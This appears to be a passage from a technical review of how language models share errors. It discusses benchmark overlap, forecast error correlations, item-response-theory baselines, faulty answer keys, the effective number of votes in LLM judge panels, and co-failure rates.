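| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The models favor some answer positions over others. GPT-4.1, for instance, chose option D only about 15 percent of the time. To calculate a chance level that accounts for this, Ding shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserved how often it chose each letter, and counted how often different models' answers still matched. The chance level does not account for matches on questions with one especially tempting wrong option.

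The models usually repeated their shared mistakes when asked again. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer in 84 to 93 percent of its attempts on average, and the Claude models did so in 70 to 87 percent. Asking the same model again would rarely have exposed the error.

The sample is very small. With 6 matches out of 12, the 95 percent interval for the Opus rate runs from about 0.25 to 0.75, which includes the chance level. The three comparisons are not independent, since they all involve GPT-4.1 and many of the same questions. All four models missed six of the questions, and the answer key may be wrong on at least one of these, where every model chose D and the key lists B. Ding calls the comparison exploratory. The results make it plausible that overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models continued beyond 2024, but they give only a rough idea of its size.

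### Forecasts that share an outcome

Forecasting questions have no known answers when they are asked, but forecasts can be scored later. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs and averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

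The correlation is much less striking than it looks because of how Spiro defines an error:

error = forecast probability − outcome,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.2. If it happens, their errors are −0.3 and −0.8, and if it doesn't, they are +0.7 and +0.2. Both errors have the same sign either way, although the models disagreed about whether the event was likely. Any two forecasts between 0 and 1 will be too low if the event happens and too high if it does not.

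Forecasters with nothing in common can therefore have highly correlated errors. Imagine two people who ignore the questions and pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1. If a share q of the events happen, the correlation between their errors is

q(1 − q) / [q(1 − q) + 1/12].

This correlation is 0.75 if half the events happen and 0.72 if 30 percent do, only slightly below the 0.77 for the three models. At the other extreme, two forecasters who always knew the true odds would give identical forecasts, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither had made a mistake.

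A fairer baseline would use forecasters as accurate as the models. Spiro reports each model's Brier score B, which is the average squared error, and its bias b, the average error. Take two equally accurate forecasters whose forecasts are related only because both tend to be higher for events that happen. If their probabilities match actual frequencies, apart from a constant bias, the correlation between their errors is

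(B − b²) / [q(1 − q)].

Averaged over the three models, the numerator of this fraction is about 0.16. The expected correlation is 0.65 if half the events happened and 0.77 if 30 percent did. Overconfidence lowers the expected correlation, and Spiro found some overconfidence in all three models. For example, if events became only eight points more frequent for every ten-point rise in the forecast, the expected correlation with half the events happening would be about 0.44. The models' average correlation of 0.77 could therefore exceed the expected correlation by anywhere from about zero to 0.3, depending on how many of the events happened and how overconfident the models were.

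Spiro also checked whether the models might have known some outcomes from training data, since they made their forecasts in 2025 about events from as early as 2019. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding the 27 percent of questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty. This exclusion does not remove the problem of the shared outcome and may make it worse, because the outcome accounts for more of the error when forecasts are less accurate.

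Spiro compares the models with people, whose errors are said to have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. This range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, not from individual forecasters on the same Metaculus questions. Their earlier paper, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), analysed about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and 28,000 forecasts of economic indicators. Mannes and colleagues explain that averaging such estimates works because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors cancel. Probabilities given for a yes-or-no question can't err in opposite directions, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. If the range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from data similar to the 2012 paper's, it is not directly comparable with the models' correlations.

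Even on the same questions, more accurate forecasters would have a lower baseline error correlation. The Metaculus community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, about half the models' score. By the formula above, two unbiased forecasters with that score would have an error correlation of about 0.34 if half the events happened. Part of any gap in error correlation between people and models could therefore reflect people's greater accuracy rather than greater independence.

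The biases are better evidence of a shared mistake than the correlation, which ignores each model's average error. Spiro found that all three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare the forecasts themselves. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this for newer models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is zero if two models give the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart, regardless of the outcome. GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 made forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that the team had trained for forecasting differed more from it.

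Good forecasters should often agree, so similar forecasts do not necessarily mean similar mistakes. The team also tested how much each model added to a group. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with at most three from any one, and scored each group's average forecast on a scale where always forecasting 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best group had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was only third best on its own. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, so the remaining models could almost completely replace either one.

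Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the groups and to score them, and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact values are uncertain. They also collected background material in advance and put it into fixed prompts, which may have made the forecasts more alike than if each model had done its own research.

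## Hard questions and faulty answer keys as rival explanations

Two models can miss the same questions because those questions are hard. They can also both give the correct answer and be marked wrong because the answer key is faulty. The baselines that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues used treat all questions as equally hard and every key as correct. Some of the overlap they found may therefore be due to hard questions and faulty keys rather than to any particular similarity between the models.

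### How difficulty alone makes models look alike

A hypothetical test has 75 easy questions and 25 hard ones. Two unrelated models each have a 95 percent chance of getting an easy question right and a 35 percent chance on a hard one, so both score about 80 percent.

| | Questions | Chance that one model errs | Chance that both err | Expected shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.2 |
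| Hard | 25 | 0.65 | 0.4225 | 10.6 |
| All | 100 | 0.20 | 0.1075 | 10.8 |

If all the questions were equally hard, two independent models with this accuracy would miss about four in common. Here they miss about 11 in common, and phi, the correlation between their right-or-wrong records, is 0.42. Yet phi is zero among the easy questions and among the hard ones.

The error agreement rate is less vulnerable to this problem because its chance level on four-option questions is one third, however hard the questions are.

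Designers of school and university exams have long dealt with difficulty through item response theory (IRT), which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the same set of answers. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo and colleagues apply it to language models. Their version is

P(model j gets question i right) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i).

Here θ_j is the model's ability and d_i reflects the question's difficulty, with higher values for easier questions. The discrimination a_i measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. When d = 0, a model of average ability (θ = 0) has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, while a model with θ = 1 has an 84 percent chance if a = 1 but only a 58 percent chance if a = 0.2.

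After fitting the formula, Jo and colleagues calculate a residual for each answer by subtracting the predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the example above, the residual is −0.35 for a miss on a hard question and −0.95 for a miss on an easy one. The correlation between two models' residuals is their excess correlation, which is positive if the models succeed and fail together more often than ability and difficulty predict.

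### Allowing for difficulty on the leaderboards

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers, so the critique comes partly from the original team. Jo and colleagues compared four null models: Kim and colleagues' baseline, Goel and colleagues' baseline, an IRT model with the same difficulty for every question, and one that let difficulty vary.

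The first three showed widespread positive correlation. When difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The team scored every answer option separately, so each four-option question on HELM became four items. A model scored 1 on an item if it chose the right option or did not choose a wrong one. The null model's fitted difficulties could therefore reflect how tempting each wrong option was, as well as how hard the question was. If most models chose the same wrong option, the null model would treat much of that agreement as expected. The results were similar when the team scored whole questions instead.

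Part of the drop follows from the arithmetic of the fit. IRT estimates each question's difficulty from the same answers that the analysis then tests. If most models miss a question, the fit rates it as hard, until the predicted number of right answers roughly matches the actual number. The residuals on each question therefore nearly cancel across the models. If they cancelled exactly and varied equally for every model, the average correlation between pairs of m models would be

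−1/(m − 1),

or about −0.01 for 72 models, however alike the models really were. This kind of analysis can show that some pairs are more alike than others, but an average near zero is poor evidence that the whole group is independent.

### When similar models determine what counts as hard

A second experiment shows the problem directly. Jo and colleagues fitted the statistical model with varying difficulty to OpenAI's models alone, which presumably share much of their design and training. The excess correlation among them was little more than noise. The team then added other developers' models step by step and re-estimated everything. The OpenAI models now appeared correlated with one another, although their answers had not changed.

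The estimated difficulties explain why. With only OpenAI models in the analysis, many questions appeared extremely easy or extremely hard because the models mostly succeeded or failed together. Other models got some of the apparently hard questions right and some of the apparently easy ones wrong, so including them moved the estimates towards the middle and made the OpenAI models' shared successes and failures stand out.

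Jo and colleagues found the same effect in simpler programs whose similarity they controlled. They trained 57 classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the remaining 17 were of two other types. The random forests looked uncorrelated when analyzed alone. Their correlation emerged as the team added the other classifiers and then 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random.

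The HELM results therefore have two possible explanations. The models may be close to independent after controlling for question difficulty, or they may be so alike that their shared weaknesses make the questions look hard. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data cannot yet distinguish the two.

### A null model can absorb any correlation

More detailed null models do not solve the problem. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of dependence among models, there is a null model under which they are independent. In the earlier worked example, models A and B were both right on 75 of 100 questions, both wrong on 15 and split on the other ten, for a phi of 0.69. One such null model sorts these questions into four types by which of the models got them right, then assigns each model a probability of answering correctly of 1 on the types it got right and 0 on the others. Results never vary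 within a type, so no correlation is left. With m models, 2^m types are always enough.

This null model fits perfectly but explains nothing, because it only relabels the models' behaviour as a property of the questions. Less extreme null models can have the same effect. Jo and colleagues gave each model several abilities instead of one, so that it could, for example, be good at algebra and bad at law. As they raised the number of abilities to 64, the excess correlations on both leaderboards fell towards zero.

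Another theorem concerns how firmly the data pin down the abilities and difficulties. Let h measure the variety among the models and questions, in whichever direction they vary least. If two versions of the null model differ by at most ε in their predictions, their underlying abilities and difficulties can differ by up to about

C ε / √h,

where C is a constant, after allowing for changes that leave the predictions exactly the same. When the models are nearly identical, h is small, and very different difficulties fit the answers almost equally well.

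### Choosing what the null model may explain

Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to begin with a diverse set of models and questions and to justify their choice. Evaluators should then decide, on theoretical grounds, which sources of agreement to let the null model account for. If several null models are reasonable, evaluators should report results for each and investigate any disagreement.

The team followed this advice by giving each model two abilities and plotting them. On HELM, the points fell along a single line that closely tracked overall accuracy, so a second ability added little. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that did not match accuracy or performance on different subjects, but lined up better with the models' contributors, families and development pipelines. A second ability would therefore hide a real effect of common origin, so the team kept the simpler null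 model and concluded that the Hugging Face models showed some monoculture.

The right null model also depends on the purpose. Someone who asks why models agree should try to remove the effect of question difficulty. But difficulty matters to someone who wants one model to check another, because it makes the checker fail mostly where the first model fails, even if the two have nothing else in common. In the example with 75 easy questions and 25 hard ones, the second model correctly answers only about 46 percent of the questions the first one misses, compared with 80 percent if all questions were equally hard.

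### When the answer key is wrong

If the answer key is wrong and two models are right, they are scored as missing the same question and choosing the same wrong option, which raises both kinds of overlap. Models A and B, for instance, chose the same option on nine of their 15 shared misses, an error agreement rate of 0.60. If five of those nine answers were correct, the real rate would be 4/10, or 0.40.

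Faulty keys distort the measurements most when models are strong, because strong models make few genuine mistakes. The table shows the expected results for two models on a four-option test with 3 percent faulty keys, assuming the models are independent and spread their errors evenly.

| True accuracy of both models | Apparent error agreement rate | Apparent CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
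| 80% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.89 | 0.35 |

Without faulty keys, every row would show 0.33 and 0. A few faulty keys can therefore make stronger models look more alike, which is the pattern both leaderboard studies reported. The effect is weaker on real tests, where models share more genuine errors than in this example. But it grows as models improve, so old benchmarks become less suitable for comparing the errors of new models.

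MMLU-Pro, the test behind both studies' Hugging Face results, contains such errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe a question about how far a hawk's falling prey travels along its curved path. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, one of the ten options, but the key gives 198.7. The original calculus problem had the right answer, and the error arose when the problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro. Another benchmark, JudgeBench, contains the same wrong answer, copied from MMLU-Pro.

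### Six unanimous errors in graduate-level science

Reading the questions is one way to tell faulty answer keys from shared mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave 198 GPQA Diamond problems to four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Liu then inspected the six problems on which the grading program found that all four gave the same wrong answer.

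Two were grading artefacts. In one, the program rejected "1, 2, and 4" because the key read "1, 2, 4". In the other, the models had written the correct pH values in a sentence. Liu judged the other four real:

- In a chemistry problem, the models gave an enthalpy of formation of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key has 11.44 kilojoules per gram.
- The models linked an absorption line from a distant source to the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen. The key names the cold atomic gas between the stars.
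- They calculated 2,500 revolutions for a particle in an accelerator, compared with 3,536 in the key.
- They identified the right fluorine compound but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

Liu attributes all four to conventions or rules of thumb that the models share. The last two are the most convincing. The two revolution counts differ by a factor of √2, so the models probably all left out the same factor. The first is doubtful because Liu describes the two enthalpies as the same quantity in different units, so the models were wrong only if the problem asked for a value per gram. The models may have been close to the keyed answer in the second, since atomic hydrogen does produce the 21-centimetre line.

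Six cases are a small number, but judging by Liu's figures, the panel was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 problems, and 20 of those answers matched the key. On 14.3 percent of a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, all four models gave the same answer and it contradicted the key. Liu suggests that having ten options per question forces wrong answers to coincide. Chance cannot be the reason, because four models guessing among nine wrong options would all choose the same one only once in 729 tries. Tempting options, shared mistakes and faulty keys are all more plausible explanations, but the case study covers only GPQA, not MMLU-Pro.

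### Larger audits

Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, looked for the same pattern in MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions about images. They used three models: InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and OpenAI's gpt-5-nano. On 134 questions, or 8.9 percent, all the readable answers chose the same option, and it differed from the key. On 17 of these, only two models gave readable answers.

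The team calls these questions candidates for review, not errors in the key. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time. Shuffling the answers among questions lowered this to 26 or 27 percent. Models that share wrong answers this often will sometimes all choose the same wrong option when the key is correct. The candidates were also most common in questions about visual perception (14.4 percent for fine details), where small models might well misread an image in the same way.

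Land and Bikel used a much larger panel of 114 models, ranging from a tiny one with 0.8 billion parameters to frontier systems, on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They added two parameters to the IRT formula: a floor c_i, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling u_i, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. With b_i as the difficulty and σ as the logistic curve, which has a shape similar to Φ,

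P(match with the key) = c_i + (u_i − c_i) σ(a_i(θ_j − b_i)).

On a hard question, stronger models should match the answer key more often if the key is correct and less often if it is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0, and flagged the 874 questions for which 0 fitted better. Of the 200 with the strongest signal, 95 percent had wrong keys, not counting those where the best answer was a matter of taste.

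That precision depends on the accuracy of the verdicts, which GPT-5.4 gave after reading other models' arguments for each answer. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking, but GPT-5.4 may still share the other models' misconceptions. However, the team reviewed the questions with the strongest signals by hand.

They also inspected the 27 questions on which every generative model disagreed with the key. They classified 22 keys as wrong and five as subjective, so none of the 27 was a clear shared mistake. In one case, the keyed answer was a single-sentence summary of how to make escargot rather than a full recipe. All 27 came from benchmarks in which models choose the best of two or more responses, and the keys for these often reflect a mechanical rule. In contrast, most of the unanimous errors that Liu found on graduate-level science questions were real or at least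 arguable. Whether unanimous disagreement with a key indicates a shared error therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

### Why neither the models nor the key can settle it

Models' answers alone cannot show whether an answer key is wrong or strong models share the same mistake. Land and Bikel's method flagged six GPQA questions as having wrong keys, although experts had written and checked the questions. Weak models answered them nearly at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option. Because a wrong key would produce the same pattern, Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not to change its answer.

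Adding correlated models to a panel adds little independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a unanimous vote from one panel of ten was worth only about as much as agreement among 3.5 independent judges. But even that may be more evidence than the answer key has behind it, because the key may come from a single author or from an older dataset that nobody rechecked.

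Sometimes the answer key and the models are both wrong. One grade-school problem asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the key gives 150 and 240 is not among the options. Any two models that choose the same option other than 150 will appear to share a mistake, even though no option was correct. Only evidence other than the models' votes can settle these cases, such as a fresh calculation, the original source or an expert who has not seen the models' answers.

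### Overlap that remains

Tempting options and faulty answer keys can explain why models choose the same wrong answer, but difficulty cannot. Questions with numerical answers offer a cleaner test. If a number is hard to estimate, unrelated models should be less accurate, but some should guess too high and others too low.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models usually erred in the same direction on rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 after corrections for extreme values and for a general tendency to misjudge very large or small quantities. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 percent of the answer keys, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3 percent, so faulty answer keys were not the main cause,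 at least for these models.

Another solution is to measure difficulty without using models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured each question's difficulty by how much the 100 people who answered it disagreed. The average correlation between nine models' errors was 0.39, and it fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty. Similar models cannot distort this measure as they can in IRT, so the result is good evidence that the difficulty of the questions for people does not fully explain the overlap in the models' errors.

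However, people and models do not always find the same questions hard. *RIDE* (2025) compared the official difficulty levels of 2,000 mathematics problems with the accuracy of 35 models and found a rank correlation of only −0.52. Controlling for human difficulty therefore does not remove difficulty that is specific to models. A question that most people get right but every model misses counts as a hard question under IRT, but as a shared weakness under a human control. The second description is more useful to anyone who hopes that one model will catch another's mistakes.

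## Shared errors in judges, panels and groups of models

Developers and researchers often use one language model to check another, because people are too slow or expensive. These judges grade benchmark answers, filter training data and supply rewards for reinforcement learning, usually without an answer key. A judge will probably miss any mistake it would make itself. How much shared mistakes matter depends on whether one model does the checking, several models vote, or a user needs only one model in a group to be right.

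### How a judge passes on its own mistakes

The simplest kind of judge answers each question itself and marks another model right whenever their answers match. The other model gets credit for wrong answers it shares with the judge, and loses credit for right answers to questions the judge got wrong:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(only the judge is wrong).

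In the earlier example of 100 questions, models A and B were both 80 percent accurate. They gave the same wrong answer to nine questions, and each correctly answered five that the other missed. If A judges B, B scores 84 percent.

Kim and colleagues applied this rule to the HELM leaderboard, using each developer's most accurate model as a judge. Each judge inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same developer. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it could not give credit for a right answer to a question it had got wrong. Such a judge makes models look closer in ability than they are.

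The judges in that test only supplied answers, but a judge that reads another model's explanation might notice its own mistake. Goel and colleagues tested judges that read other models' answers. They gave 39 models the same 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions in multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice results to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, measured with CAPA. Nine judges marked every free-text answer right or wrong without an answer key.

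Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 percent.

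A judge can produce this pattern just by accepting mistakes that it would make itself, without any separate preference for similar models. Excluding a developer's own models from the judging therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. All nine judges were open-weight models from 2024, so the effect may differ in size in current frontier judges.

### When two models accept the same false claim

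A checker can also judge individual claims as true or false. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) defines false agreement as the share of false claims that two models both accept. Let p₁ and p₂ be the models' error rates on false claims, which are the shares of those claims that each accepts, and let ρ be the correlation (phi) between their errors.

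Rearranging the formula for phi gives

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that independent models would have, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table shows the result for error rates of 10 and 5 percent.

| Error correlation ρ | False agreement | Share of the better model's errors that the other rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
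| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5.0% | 0% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by only 0.7 percentage points. With the correlation still at 0.36, halving the weaker model's error rate to 5 percent reduces false agreement slightly more, to 2.0 percent. A more independent checker can therefore be a worse choice if it is less accurate.

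Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five collections of claims. For each model they recorded the probability of "Yes" when they asked whether a claim was true, and a second verdict from a linear probe that they trained on the model's internal activations to separate true from false claims. They fitted the probes in two ways, from the average activations for true and false claims (mass-mean) and by logistic regression.

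The team then used the probes to compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated across families, but false agreement barely changed. One reason is that two families had only one model each, and these models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in cross-family pairs. When the team excluded them, within-family and cross-family pairs were about equally accurate. With mass-mean probes, the correlation term then fell from 4.9 to 3.8 percent of false claims, while the term p₁p₂ stayed near 5 percent. With logistic probes, false agreement was 8.4 percent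 in both groups. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so knowing which families two models come from does little to predict how often both will accept the same false claim.

Probes could avoid shared errors if models encoded the truth internally but failed to express it. Mass-mean probes reduced false agreement to 9.1 percent, from 13.3 percent for text answers adjusted to accept the same number of claims, but nearly all of the reduction came from greater accuracy. The p₁p₂ term fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percent. The error correlation was 0.28 for the mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the text answers, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The logistic probes' errors were clearly more correlated than those of the text answers.

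The comparison favours the probes on accuracy, because the team trained them on labelled claims and gave the text answers no such help. Both probes in a pair also learned from the same examples, which could make their errors more alike. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation by 0.04 for logistic probes and not at all for mass-mean probes, so shared examples explain little of the correlation.

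Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this by pairing each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false.

On three of the collections, typically 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false. This check could prove an error rate of at least 2 to 11 percent. It cannot detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. All of these results concern fixed claims, and a model checking text that another model wrote might share more of that model's errors.

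### How many votes a panel is worth

Using several judges should help if their mistakes cancel out. Suppose a panel has k judges whose errors each have variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation φ. The variance of the average error has k terms of size σ² and k(k − 1) terms of size φσ², all divided by k²:

variance of the average = (σ²/k) · [1 + (k − 1)φ].

With n independent judges the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

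n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

The effective number of votes equals the number of judges when φ is 0 and falls to one when φ is 1. For any value in between, it cannot exceed 1/φ, however many judges are added.

Kohli asked nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, effective votes. Five of the judges would provide almost 2.0, and an unlimited number of similar judges only 2.6.

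The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 questions, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8 percent. On two related tests the best judge did better than the panel, scoring 84.2 percent against 77.7 on one and 91.2 percent against 88.7 on the other. But nobody can pick the best judge in advance without some known correct answers, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice for someone who has none.

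Kohli also simulated how the panel would have done if the judges' errors were independent. The simulation drew each judge's vote separately, using that judge's own pattern of mistakes at three levels of difficulty. The majority was right about 94 percent of the time, 22 points more than the real panel. Difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of that gap, or 13.5 percent when the simulation used ten levels instead of three. Questions that are hard only for models could still account for some of the rest.

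Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 questions, that answer was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly lowered the effective number of judges, to 1.9. Using judges from different developers did not help much either. The three most correlated pairs were all made up of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

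Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for people, about twice the figure for the models. The estimate comes from a simulation that drew ten answers to each question from the pooled human responses, as if annotators were interchangeable. A real person may make the same kind of mistake on many questions, and two people with the same habit would then err together. The simulation removes this source of correlation. The human majority also defined the correct answers, which favours people further.

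More recent judges are more accurate but no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares judges that choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for such judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. After the team adjusted for difficulty using the open-weight judges' results, the average correlation among the study's six frontier judges was still 0.47.

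Treating correlated votes as independent can also produce false confidence in a comparison between two systems. The team repeatedly drew samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side. In one category, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference in 28 percent of samples where a test that counted each response pair once did not.

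A larger effective number does not guarantee better decisions. When the team added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 percent. The open-weight judges made different mistakes, but they also made more of them and were right only about 66 percent of the time.

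The measure can even move in the wrong direction. In another experiment, the team changed the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong more often. The panel's majority was then wrong more often too, but the measured correlation fell and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. An average over all pairs can hide a small group of judges that is large enough to swing the vote.

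A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models from different developers with three prompts each to check product information for Amazon, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The 21 combinations had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet none of them did better than the panel. Three models with one prompt each were also more accurate than one model with three prompts (91.8 percent compared with 89.9).

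However, the team's method for setting the correct labels favoured the panel. If the majority matched the label that the data generator had assigned, as it did for 89 percent of products, the team accepted that label without human review, so no single judge could beat the panel on those products. Better evidence comes from an audit in which a human expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, but none of the 100 on which the judges had been unanimous. Checking a product description is probably easier than Kohli's task, which included many sentences that people disagreed about.

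### When every model fails

A user with several models may need only one of them to be right. A router, for instance, sends each question to whichever model seems most likely to answer it correctly. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, including a majority vote, fails on the questions that all of them get wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot determine β, even when they are all zero. Here are two possible outcomes for three models, A, B and C, on four yes-or-no questions.

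| Question | Wrong in the first outcome | Wrong in the second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both outcomes, each model misses two questions and any two models share exactly one miss, as independence would predict, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the co-failure rate β is 0 in the first outcome and 25 percent in the second. A perfect router would answer all four questions correctly in the first outcome and three in the second, while a majority vote would answer one correctly in the first and three in the second. The co-failure rate therefore limits how well a router can choose among models, but it doesn't show how accurate their majority vote will be.

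Chen measured co-failure among up to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open-weight models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, programming problems, and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond.

| Test | Models | Questions | Missed by every model | Co-failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
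| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to about 3%) |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

The average pairwise correlation was almost the same on programming (0.27) and multiple-choice GPQA (0.25), but only the programming test had questions that every model missed. On MATH-500, Chen fitted a statistical model to the overlap between every pair of models. The fitted model predicted a co-failure rate of 2.3 percent, less than half the observed rate.

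Some of the 17 failures on MATH-500 may not be genuine. Liu collected 12 answers from Qwen3-235B to each of the benchmark's 500 problems, and at least one answer was right on 98.6 percent of them. That leaves seven problems unsolved, so Qwen must have solved at least ten of the 17 that all 67 models missed in Chen's test. Chen's pool included a version of the same model. Repeated attempts do help a model, but Chen's 67 models also had 67 attempts at each problem between them. Strict grading or answers that hit a length limit could explain part of the 5.2 percent.

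The GPQA result shows how much the format matters. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, all of them would miss a question less than once in a million times. A co-failure rate of zero is therefore very weak evidence that the models know the answer. Chen removed the options from the same set of questions and had five language models compare each free-text answer with the reference answer. On ten of 79 questions, every model then gave a wrong answer.

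Part of the increase comes from using 18 models instead of 52, since every model is more likely to fail in a smaller group. Still, 18 random guessers would all miss a four-option question only 0.6 percent of the time. The co-failure rate also depends on how strictly the judges graded. It was 3.8 percent if one judge's approval was enough and 24.1 percent if all of them had to approve. Because it was above zero under every rule, multiple-choice tests probably fail to detect some co-failure, but the amount is uncertain.

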